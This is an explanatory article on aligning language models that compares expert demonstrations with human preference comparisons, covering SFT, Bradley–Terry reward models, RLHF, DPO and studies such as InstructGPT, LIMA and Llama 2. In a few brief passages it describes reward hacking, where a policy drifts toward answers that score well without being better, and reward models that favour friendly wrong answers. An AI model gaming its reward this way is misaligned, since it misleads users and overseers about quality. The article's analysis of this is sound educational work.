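# Expert demonstrations versus human preference data for aligning language models

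## The two kinds of data and how models learn from them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by choosing one token after another. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, it learns to predict text collected largely from the internet. The resulting model has broad knowledge and writes fluently, but it often fails to follow instructions and can give misleading or unsafe answers. A later stage, alignment, trains the model to answer as its developers and users intend, using two kinds of data. An expert demonstration is a prompt with a desired answer written by an expert. A preference comparison is a prompt with two answers, one of which a judge marked as better. Since 2022, developers have commonly trained models on demonstrations first and then on comparisons. People disagree about whether demonstrations could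 replace comparisons, partly because they mean different things by "replace".

Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase and store credit for unopened goods within 60 days. A customer bought headphones 37 days ago and has not opened the box. She was in hospital when the refund deadline passed, and she asks for her money back. The prompt, $x$, is her message and the shop's rules.

To make a demonstration, an experienced customer-service agent writes the reply $y^*$: "I'm sorry you were in hospital. The refund period has ended, so I can't return the money to your card, but because the box is unopened I can give you store credit for the full price. Shall I send a return label?" The demonstration is the pair $(x, y^*)$.

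To make a comparison, the developers have the model write two replies. Reply A reads, "Refunds are available within 30 days of purchase. Your purchase falls outside this period." Reply B reads, "I'm sorry to hear about your hospital stay. The refund period has ended, but I can ask a manager whether an exception is possible." A judge picks B. The comparison is the triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$, where $y^+$ is the better answer, B, and $y^-$ is the worse answer, A.

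The demonstration and the comparison hold different information. The demonstration includes the store credit, which neither A nor B mentions, so choosing between them could not introduce it. The comparison shows that the model's curt refusal is a fault, which the demonstration does not show. Winning the comparison does not make B a good answer, because the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives, as Lambert stresses in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

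### Learning from demonstrations

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model in training, known as the policy and written $\pi$, receives the prompt and the expert's answer up to some token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the expert's next token becomes more probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

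$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $|y^*|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $y^*_{<t}$ is the part of it before token $t$. The prompt supplies context but adds no terms to the sum. A token to which the policy gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. If the policy rarely writes "store credit" after an apology and a refusal, most of the loss on the agent's reply will sit at that phrase.

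Minimising this loss, averaged over many prompts, has the same solution as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's distribution of answers to the policy's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they match. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes SFT as a form of behavioural cloning, an older technique in which a learner imitates an expert using a fixed record of the expert's choices. The loss does not use the policy's own answers. Reply A could remain fairly probable after training, and this would affect the loss only through the probability that A takes away from the agent's wording.

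### Learning from comparisons

A choice between two replies supplies no text to imitate, so the classic method first turns choices into scores. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number $r(x, y)$. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer, which would predict tokens, with one that outputs a single value. To link scores to choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

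$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If B scores 2 and A scores 1, the reward model predicts that a judge will pick B with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. Here the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked B and 1.31 if the judge picked A. The formula assumes that judges share one scale of quality and differ only by random noise, which is not always true.

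Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same preference probability, 0.73, as any other two scores one point apart. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons can therefore reveal only differences in reward, not its absolute level. Since adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted all scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

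Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy against the reward model. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the policy. A reward model is only an approximation, however, and a policy under this pressure can drift towards answers that score well without being better, a failure known as reward hacking. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as SFT left it:

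$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and B scores one point higher, then with $\beta = 1$ the new policy writes B 2.7 times as often as A. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000.

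The same formula shows how optimisation can go beyond the data. Suppose the reference policy offers store credit in one of every thousand replies, and the reward model scores those replies five points above all others, which are tied. With $\beta = 1$, optimisation raises their share to about one in eight, even if no judge ever saw such a reply. This requires the reward model to score the replies correctly and the reference policy to write them sometimes, since zero multiplied by any factor stays zero.

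In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), avoids the need to. Solving the formula above for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

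$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that B beats A is one half. Training then raises B's probability relative to A's. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can fall even while both replies become less likely. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, and in its original form it doesn't need new answers from the policy during training.

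A reward model can also be useful without further training of the policy. In best-of-N, the policy generates N answers and developers keep the one the reward model scores highest. They can do this for every user request, which takes N times as much compute for generation, or do it once to produce better training data.

### Who writes the answers

Demonstrations come from outside the model, while comparisons usually rank answers written by the model itself or a closely related one. Lambert calls such comparisons "on-policy", loosely borrowing a term from reinforcement learning. Models write differently, and a comparison is most useful when it concerns mistakes that the model being trained actually makes. He argues that instruction data does not need to be on-policy, because developers train a base model on it directly and the loss does not compare answers. For InstructGPT, most of the ranked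 answers came from models trained with SFT, and some came from models trained further with PPO.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of preference pairs for DPO, starting from the same SFT checkpoint of a fully open 8-billion-parameter model. One run used ready-made pairs, whose answers came from a pool of 24 models, and the other used fresh pairs that the model itself generated during training. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions, the score went from 80.2 to 80.0 with the ready-made pairs and to 86.1 with the fresh ones. On Multi-IF, another instruction-following test, it rose from 74.0 to 77.2 with the ready-made pairs and to 81.4 with the fresh ones. The two runs also used different judges and settings, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole gap.

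Zeng and colleagues define the expert demonstrator as typically a human, but sometimes a very large and well-aligned model such as GPT-4. In the documented pipelines of 2026, the demonstrator is usually a model. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the answers for 3.7 million mathematics examples, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote about 3.5 million programming examples. For chat, the developers sampled several replies to each prompt from another strong model, GLM-5, and kept the one that a reward model rated highest.

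That last step, best-of-N, makes the two kinds of data harder to separate. The selected response has the form of a demonstration, but the reward model that chose it learned from comparisons. A model trained only on such responses still learns indirectly from preference data.

### The pipeline in 2022 and in 2026

Ouyang and colleagues set the pattern that Liu and colleagues describe as the typical three-stage pipeline. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 training prompts, and SFT on these produced the starting policy. The contractors also ranked four to nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings. PPO then trained the policy on 31,000 further prompts that needed no human labels. Ranking produced more comparisons for the contractors' time, because four ranked answers yield six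 pairs and nine yield 36.

The Apertus 1.5 models, released in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, show how this pattern has developed. Their developers published the data for every stage. SFT uses 3,707,851 text examples and a much larger amount of image data. About a quarter of the text examples concern mathematics and reasoning, another quarter are multilingual, and a fifth involve code or tools. Strong open models generated many of the answers. The first round of SFT damaged the models' ability to use very long inputs, and a second round restores it.

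The next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, relies on a program that checks the policy's answers, not on demonstrations or preference data. The program compares a mathematical result with the known answer, runs code against tests, or confirms that a reply obeys a formatting rule. Xu and colleagues used 349,300 prompts whose answers could be checked this way. No program can check whether a reply to the customer with the headphones is considerate, so the stage after it uses preference data.

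For the comparisons, the developers had the pool of 24 models answer a common set of prompts. A large model, Qwen3-235B, rated each answer from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to each prompt formed a pair, giving 245,898 pairs. The 70B model trained on these with DPO and then on pairs of its own answers. The 8B model instead used only its own answers for DPO. It wrote 12 answers to each of 242,688 prompts, a smaller judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored them for helpfulness, and the best and worst formed a pair. Only the 8B model then went through a short final stage, in which a judge model wrote comments on how its replies could better follow the project's published charter.

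Other 2026 pipelines have similar proportions. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 2,153,716 SFT examples and 259,922 preference pairs for its 7-billion-parameter instruction model, or about eight demonstrations per comparison. An Arabic–English pipeline in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has about 2.94 million demonstrations and 195,000 pairs, or about fifteen per comparison, the same as for Apertus. InstructGPT had the opposite balance. Its 33,000 rankings contained at least 198,000 pairs, about fifteen for every demonstration, although pairs from the same ranking give the reward model largely overlapping information. The most likely reason for the reversal is that models can write answers far more cheaply than contractors can, so the number of demonstrations is a poor measure of how much human expertise went into them.

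RLHF with a separate reward model is also still in use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training a specialised chat model, which serves as a teacher, mainly by this method. The reward model compares each answer with a fixed reply from another strong model, and the data includes newly collected preferences.

### What "replace" can mean

In its strictest form, the claim that demonstrations are enough means that developers train a model to imitate them and then stop. A shop, for example, would collect its agents' replies, run SFT on them and release the model, without a reward model or human comparisons of answers. Testing this claim requires a second model that is also trained on comparisons. If the demonstrations came from a model that had itself been through RLHF, equal performance would show that the new model doesn't need comparisons of its own, but not that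 comparisons were never needed.

A looser meaning keeps the optimisation but changes the source of the reward. Developers derive the training signal from the demonstrations instead of judges' choices, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), one of the methods that Zeng and colleagues present, pairs each demonstrated answer with the policy's own answer to the same prompt and always treats the demonstrated one as better. In the refund case, the agent's reply would count as better than both A and B without anyone having to judge. The policy still learns from a contrast between better and worse answers.

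In the weakest sense, demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons needed to reach a given level of quality. The standard pipeline already relies on this to some degree, since SFT supplies both RLHF's starting policy and the reference for its KL penalty. If SFT has already taught the policy to offer store credit, judges can compare replies on tone or clarity instead of on whether they include the offer. Evidence for this claim would be a plot of quality against the number of comparisons for models that started with different amounts of demonstration data.

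## The case that demonstrations can replace preferences

Most researchers who defend this view would still train the policy against a reward, as RLHF does, and change only the source of the reward. In the preliminary notes *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun (2024) questioned how well preference datasets work and proposed getting more out of demonstrations, which developers normally use only for SFT. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) developed the notes into a method, tested it and called the approach Alignment from Demonstrations.

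Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, argue that demonstrations already contain implicit preferences. An agent who writes the store-credit reply has decided against a curt refusal, so nobody needs to ask her to compare the two. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, make the narrower point that SFT teaches a model to reproduce an expert's answers but doesn't yield an explicit objective that developers could inspect, optimise or use to choose between answers. They advise combining such an objective with SFT when human demonstrations are scarce.

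### Four complaints about comparisons

Sun and van der Schaar list four problems with preference data: noise, cost, modelling assumptions and privacy. They claim that demonstrations avoid all of them.

The noise arises because annotators usually compare two answers from the same model, which are often so similar that the choice can be close to arbitrary. If two replies to the customer with the headphones differ by 0.1 in score, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a judge will pick the better one only 52.5% of the time. People disagree even when the answers come from different models. In *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), pairs of crowd workers agreed on such comparisons about 82% of the time, counting a half agreement when only one of them called a tie.

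Noisy comparisons can still be useful, because random errors tend to cancel out as the number of comparisons grows. Using one model for both answers makes the labels noisy, but it also has an advantage, which Sun and van der Schaar themselves describe. A reward model trained to tell an expert's answers from a small model's may learn the expert's formatting or favourite verbs instead of what makes the answers good. It cannot take this shortcut when both answers come from the same model.

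The cost objection to preference data concerns repeated querying of annotators. Comparisons work best on the current policy's own answers, which change during training, so annotators would ideally keep judging new ones throughout. Sun and van der Schaar consider this prohibitively expensive. Demonstrations don't go out of date as the policy changes, because they contain none of its answers. But this argument weighs the most demanding way of collecting comparisons against a single purchase of demonstrations. Sun acknowledges that preference data are generally assumed to be much easier and cheaper to collect. The objection is also weaker when a model judges the answers, as for the smaller Apertus model.

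The modelling assumptions are those of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used to rate chess players. Sun identifies three ways in which answers differ from chess players:

- Prompts come from many domains, and some are harder to judge than others. Putting all the answers on one scale is like using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker.
- A chess player plays many games, but an answer may appear in only one or two comparisons, which is little evidence for a score.
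- Chess ratings change after every game, so later results can correct earlier errors. A fixed dataset may not allow this.

Sun writes out a fuller model that allows for differences in difficulty. In an equivalent form, it is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{(v_A^2 + v_B^2)/2}}\right),$$

where $v$ measures how hard an answer is to evaluate. The usual formula sets every $v$ to 1. Suppose answer A is one point better than B, but both concern a subtle medical question and have $v = 3$. Judges will then pick A 58% of the time instead of 73%, and the usual formula will interpret this as a gap of only a third of a point. Sun thinks that learning $v$ from the data could potentially fix the problems of mixed domains and of too few comparisons per answer. If so, much of this complaint applies to the common way of fitting reward models and not to comparisons as such.

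Some methods based on demonstrations also use the Bradley–Terry formula. Zeng, Liu and colleagues build the same kind of pairs as SPIN, in which the demonstration always wins, and train their reward model on them with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Sun and van der Schaar instead train a classifier that labels one answer at a time.

Privacy rules can make preference data hard to collect. A hospital, for instance, can't always send patients' questions to outside annotators or to a commercial model. If its doctors' answers are already on file, the hospital can train on them without sharing anything. But this advantage depends on who handles the data. The same doctors could compare pairs of answers on the hospital's own computers, which would keep the preference data private too, and a developer who uses an outside company's model to write demonstrations has to send it every prompt.

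### Alignment as imitation learning

The argument that demonstrations can replace preference comparisons comes from reinforcement learning, which describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of states, the actions available in them, the dynamics (the rule by which an action leads to the next state) and a reward. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. If the text ends in "I can give you store" and the model chooses "credit", the new text always ends in "I can give you store credit". The model usually receives a reward only when the answer is complete.

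Few learners have dynamics as simple as a language model's. A robot learning to pour tea from recordings needs a real arm or a good simulator to find out where its own movements lead. A language model needs neither, so its developers can generate as many practice answers as their computing budget allows, without annotators, and lack only a reward for those answers.

Sun treats alignment from a fixed dataset as *online* imitation learning, meaning that the learner can try actions and see the states that follow, even if nobody is available to score them. In this description, RLHF is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, because it infers a reward from human data and then optimises it. Demonstrations are another possible source of that reward. Sun and van der Schaar obtain it from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the outputs of two sources apart.

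Practice matters because behavioural cloning has a known weakness. SFT trains the policy to continue the expert's text, but in use the policy has to continue its own. Suppose it writes "Your refund period is still open" to the customer with the headphones. No demonstration continues from that mistake, so the next sentence is more likely to be wrong too. Sun and van der Schaar restate a 2011 result by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell on how such mistakes accumulate. If a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step on the expert's states, the bound on its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps grows as $T^2\varepsilon$. If it learns the right actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound grows as $T\varepsilon$. For a reply of 200 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, these terms are 20 and 0.1.

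The smaller bound holds only if an expert supplies the right action in the states the learner reaches, which weakens the argument. The shop's agent would have to correct the policy's half-finished replies repeatedly, and Sun and van der Schaar object to the same kind of querying in RLHF. Their method replaces the expert's corrections with a fixed set of demonstrations and a learned reward, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to it. Because the dynamics are known, the policy can practice easily, but how much it gains depends on how good the learned reward is.

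The dynamics are also known only within a single reply. After the shop's model offers store credit, the customer writes the next message, and no rule predicts what she will say. Practising whole conversations would require real customers or a model that imitates them.

### LIMA and the claim that a few examples suffice

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues ran a prominent test of a stricter claim, that imitating good demonstrations is enough on its own. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without a reward model or preference comparisons, and called the result LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment". They collected 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote the answers for another 200 themselves, and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They explained their approach with the *superficial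 alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In separate tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to 16 times more data from the same source did not improve results, but filtering the training answers for quality did.

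LIMA and DaVinci003 differed in their pre-training as well as their alignment, so the comparison between them doesn't show that preference data add nothing. LIMA was also less reliable than commercial products. Zhou and colleagues found that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer. With only 13 safety examples in its training data, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

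Human preferences also helped to select LIMA's training data. The 400 Stack Exchange answers each had a score of at least 10 and were the top answers to highly rated questions, and the 150 stories were among the most upvoted posts on the Reddit forum. Readers had therefore already voted for more than half of the examples. LIMA didn't train a reward model on those votes, but its demonstrations still depended partly on comparative judgement.

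Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of problems and the mathematics-trained copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers side by side, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers on 84.4% of the problems and the other copy's on 0.24%. Improvements in style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data.

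These results are evidence against the idea that 1,000 general examples are enough, but they count less against demonstrations themselves, because adding more demonstrations produced the gains. They also show a danger in preference data, since a reward model trained on the choices of judges who prefer friendly wrong answers to plain correct ones will learn to score the wrong answers higher.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the related criticism that experiments with few examples show that superficial methods work to some degree, but don't measure how much of alignment is superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure it in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. The hypothesis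 is then that, for many hard tasks, access to a pretrained model makes this program much shorter. The program can contain fine-tuning data, a few changed parameters or a prompt.

For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong performance from the tested models, which had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Models that had only been pre-trained typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, and post-training shortened the necessary program by several orders of magnitude. Finding a small program may still take a long search through a lot of data, which these lengths don't measure. The result therefore supports LIMA's claim that adaptation takes little information, but it doesn't show that a few demonstrations can provide that information.

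### Who wrote the demonstrations

Sun states that expert-made demonstrations are "always of much higher quality" than preference data. Sun and van der Schaar repeat the claim, though elsewhere they soften "always" to "typically". Neither work measures the difference, and Sun and van der Schaar say they haven't fully explored how the quality, diversity and coverage of demonstrations affect the results. The evidence also comes mostly from demonstrations that other models wrote.

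| Work | Who wrote the demonstrations | Which models learned from them | How preferences may have entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Website contributors and the researchers | LLaMA 65B | Readers' votes on more than half of the examples |
| Sun and van der Schaar | GPT-4 | GPT-2 and Gemma 2B | GPT-4's own RLHF training |
| Zeng, Liu and colleagues, summarisation | A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters | Pythia 1B | The demonstrator's RLHF training on human preferences |
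| Wiliński and colleagues | GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B | Another model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which feed the reward |

In the three recent works, a strong model wrote answers for a much weaker one to learn from. It is not surprising that GPT-2, released in 2019, benefited from imitating GPT-4's answers. These experiments cannot show whether a strong model would benefit as much from a human expert's answers. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstrations are not human data.

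Who writes the demonstrations also affects the comparison with preference data. Sun and van der Schaar took their preference pairs from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. SFT on the answers that annotators had preferred brought negligible improvement, while SFT on GPT-4's answers worked much better. This supports the claim that the demonstrations were of higher quality in this case, but the likely reason is that GPT-4 was a better writer, so the result is little evidence about the two kinds of data in general. GPT-4's content filter also reduced 42,500 harmlessness prompts to 25,600 demonstrations, perhaps removing some of the requests for which a model most needs a good example.

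Supporters have a good reply to these objections, which is that demonstrations only need to be better than what the policy can already write. An organisation can reasonably expect this if it has skilled staff and starts from a weak model. Experts can also add what the policy's replies lack, as the shop's agent did with the store credit. The mathematics is the same whether the demonstrator is a person or a model, and most of LIMA's data shows that people can write useful demonstrations.

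GPT-4 was itself trained with RLHF, but this is evidence only against the broader claim that alignment never needed comparisons. To test that claim, the same human experts would have to spend equal time writing answers for one model and comparing answers for another. None of these works includes such an experiment.

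## The case that preferences supply what demonstrations cannot

People who defend preference comparisons usually accept that demonstrations are useful, and most of them train on demonstrations first. But they argue, for three reasons, that people who compare responses can teach a model things that people who write demonstrations can't.

Judging an answer is easier than writing one. Someone who couldn't draft the shop's reply about the headphones can still see that reply A is cold. Liu and colleagues add that politeness, tone and creativity are hard to capture in a single correct answer, but people can often say which of two answers is better in these respects.

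Comparisons also provide feedback on the policy's own mistakes, because the judge sees the replies it generates. Finally, people can recognise quality that they couldn't produce themselves, so a reward learned from their choices may favour an answer better than any of them could write.

### Behaviour that people can recognise but not perform

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which nobody could demonstrate because no person has such a body. A person repeatedly watched two clips of the robot moving, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices using the Bradley–Terry assumption, while the policy trained against the reward model's latest scores. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do consecutive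 backflips and land upright each time.

They also tested the method on standard robotics tasks and Atari games, hiding the true score from the policy. On eight robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. The games were harder. In Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing and hard to judge.

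Another experiment by Christiano and colleagues supports the argument about real mistakes. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model was trained only on the policy's early play and learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes. Ongoing feedback gives comparisons an advantage over a fixed set of demonstrations, but it also causes the cost that Sun and van der Schaar complain about.

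The backflip example doesn't fully carry over to language models, because people can write a refund reply themselves. For text, the claim is only that judging is easier than writing, and how much easier depends on the task.

### Summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI researchers applied the method to short summaries of Reddit posts. The demonstrations were the posters' own summaries. After running SFT on these, the researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons from paid labellers, fitted a reward model and trained the policy with PPO.

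One argument for preference data is that the SFT loss treats serious and trivial errors alike. Suppose that after "I can give you", the policy gives the demonstrated word "store" a probability of 0.5 and "a refund" the other half. Later, after "Shall I send a return", it gives the demonstrated word "label" 0.5 and "slip" the other half. Each demonstrated word adds 0.69 to the loss, although a refund would break the shop's rules and "slip" would change nothing. A judge comparing whole replies would care only about the refund.

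Labellers compared each model's summaries with those the posters had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only with SFT. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. With length controlled, labellers still preferred the summaries of the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the posters' about 65% of the time.

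This was a strong result for comparisons, but the demonstrations were weak. Forum users had written them as a line or two added to their own posts, while the labellers had detailed instructions and regular checks on their work. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have had labellers spend the same time writing good summaries, but they did not run it because it was too expensive.

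Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons took thousands of hours to collect, which also casts some doubt on how much easier judging is than writing. Even at 2,000 hours, each comparison would have taken nearly two minutes, against three to five seconds for the robot clips. The labellers had to read each post before judging its summaries, and someone who has read a post may not need much longer to write 40 words about it. The saving should be larger for long or specialised answers, and Stiennon and colleagues expected their method to scale best where good demonstrations take great skill or time.

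### InstructGPT and Llama 2

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with their largest SFT model, which had 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the answers of the RLHF model of the same size over the SFT model's 73.4% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model hadn't merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

The experiment also shows how much good demonstrations matter. Two other versions of the model each learned from about a million examples from public collections of language tasks. Labellers preferred their answers to the SFT model's less than 30% of the time, even though the SFT model had learned from only about 13,000 prompts.

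But the RLHF model had everything the SFT model had, plus the contractors' rankings and about twelve times as much training computation. The result shows that comparisons added a lot to these demonstrations. It doesn't show what the contractors could have achieved by writing more answers instead of ranking.

Meta's developers faced that choice when building the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). They examined 180 examples and found that their SFT model's answers were often as good as the handwritten ones. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and shifted their effort to comparisons, collecting more than 1.4 million, or about 50 for every demonstration. They collected new comparisons weekly because a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers become less like those it was trained on.

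Meta's chat model improved over successive rounds of RLHF. According to the company's own reward models, it beat ChatGPT on helpfulness and safety after the third round. Human raters favored the final 70-billion-parameter version less strongly, preferring it on 36% of prompts, preferring ChatGPT on 32.5%, and rating the two equal on 31.5%. The improvement across rounds can't be attributed to comparisons alone, because the prompts and reward models also changed.

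*Llama 2* also explains why its developers, many of whom had at first preferred demonstrations, changed their minds. Even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and an SFT model learns the whole range, including the bad answers. If one in twenty of the shop's recorded replies is rude, a perfect imitator will be rude one time in twenty. If a reward model scores rude replies three points below the others, optimisation with $\beta = 1$ cuts their share to about one in 380. A supervisor could get a similar benefit by deleting the rude replies before SFT, but would then be judging answers too.

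"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" suggests that annotators are "arguably" more consistent when comparing answers than when writing them. The paper doesn't measure this, and its other results show that judges often disagree. When three raters independently judged the helpfulness of the same answers, their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was lowest when the models were about equally good. The helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of the choices that annotators had marked as clear-cut, but only 55% of those marked as negligible or unsure. As a policy improves and its answers become more alike, more of the comparisons are likely to be this difficult.

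Some developers argue by analogy that annotators can usefully compare answers they couldn't have written, just as people who can't paint can still criticise a painting. They conjecture that RLHF explains why models outperform human annotators on some tasks. But annotators' judgement is also limited, and they may choose an answer because it agrees with them.

### When judging is easier to learn than writing

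Even if people find it easier to judge answers than to write them, judging might not be easier for a model to learn. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, examines why RLHF usually beats DPO when both learn from the same comparisons. This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling new answers from the policy adds none.

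"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" proves that, under ideal conditions, fitting a policy directly to preference data by maximum likelihood gives the same result as training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it with reinforcement learning. A policy can itself serve as a reward model by scoring each answer with the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The two methods lead to the same policies if the separate reward model can represent exactly the same set of scoring rules and training finds the true optimum. With a reference policy, RLHF and DPO also agree, provided the model can represent the policies that best fit the data.

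In the refund example, if judges choose reply B over reply A 73% of the time and the reference policy writes both equally often, RLHF with $\beta = 1$ makes B 2.7 times as likely as A, as calculated earlier. DPO's loss is lowest when its predicted preference for B is also 73%, which requires the same ratio.

In practice the results differed. The researchers trained small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss throughout, so that only the training pairs changed. Ordinary DPO used pairs from the human comparisons. For the online version, the researchers trained a reward model on those same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and paired the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest. GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones.

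| Training | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, for twice as long | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The online version starting from SFT took as many training steps as ordinary DPO, so longer training doesn't explain its advantage.

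The researchers' preferred explanation is a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that checking an answer is simpler than producing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to learn complicated ones, so a reward model can learn a simple checking rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO searches all possible policies.

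To write the store-credit reply, the policy has to determine that 37 days is too late for a refund but early enough for credit, account for the unopened box, and choose about fifty tokens to express this. A judge needs the same shop rules but only has to check that the reply offers something the customer can have, promises nothing she can't, and is kind. If a reward model learns these checks from a few hundred comparisons, it can score any number of new replies without further human judgments.

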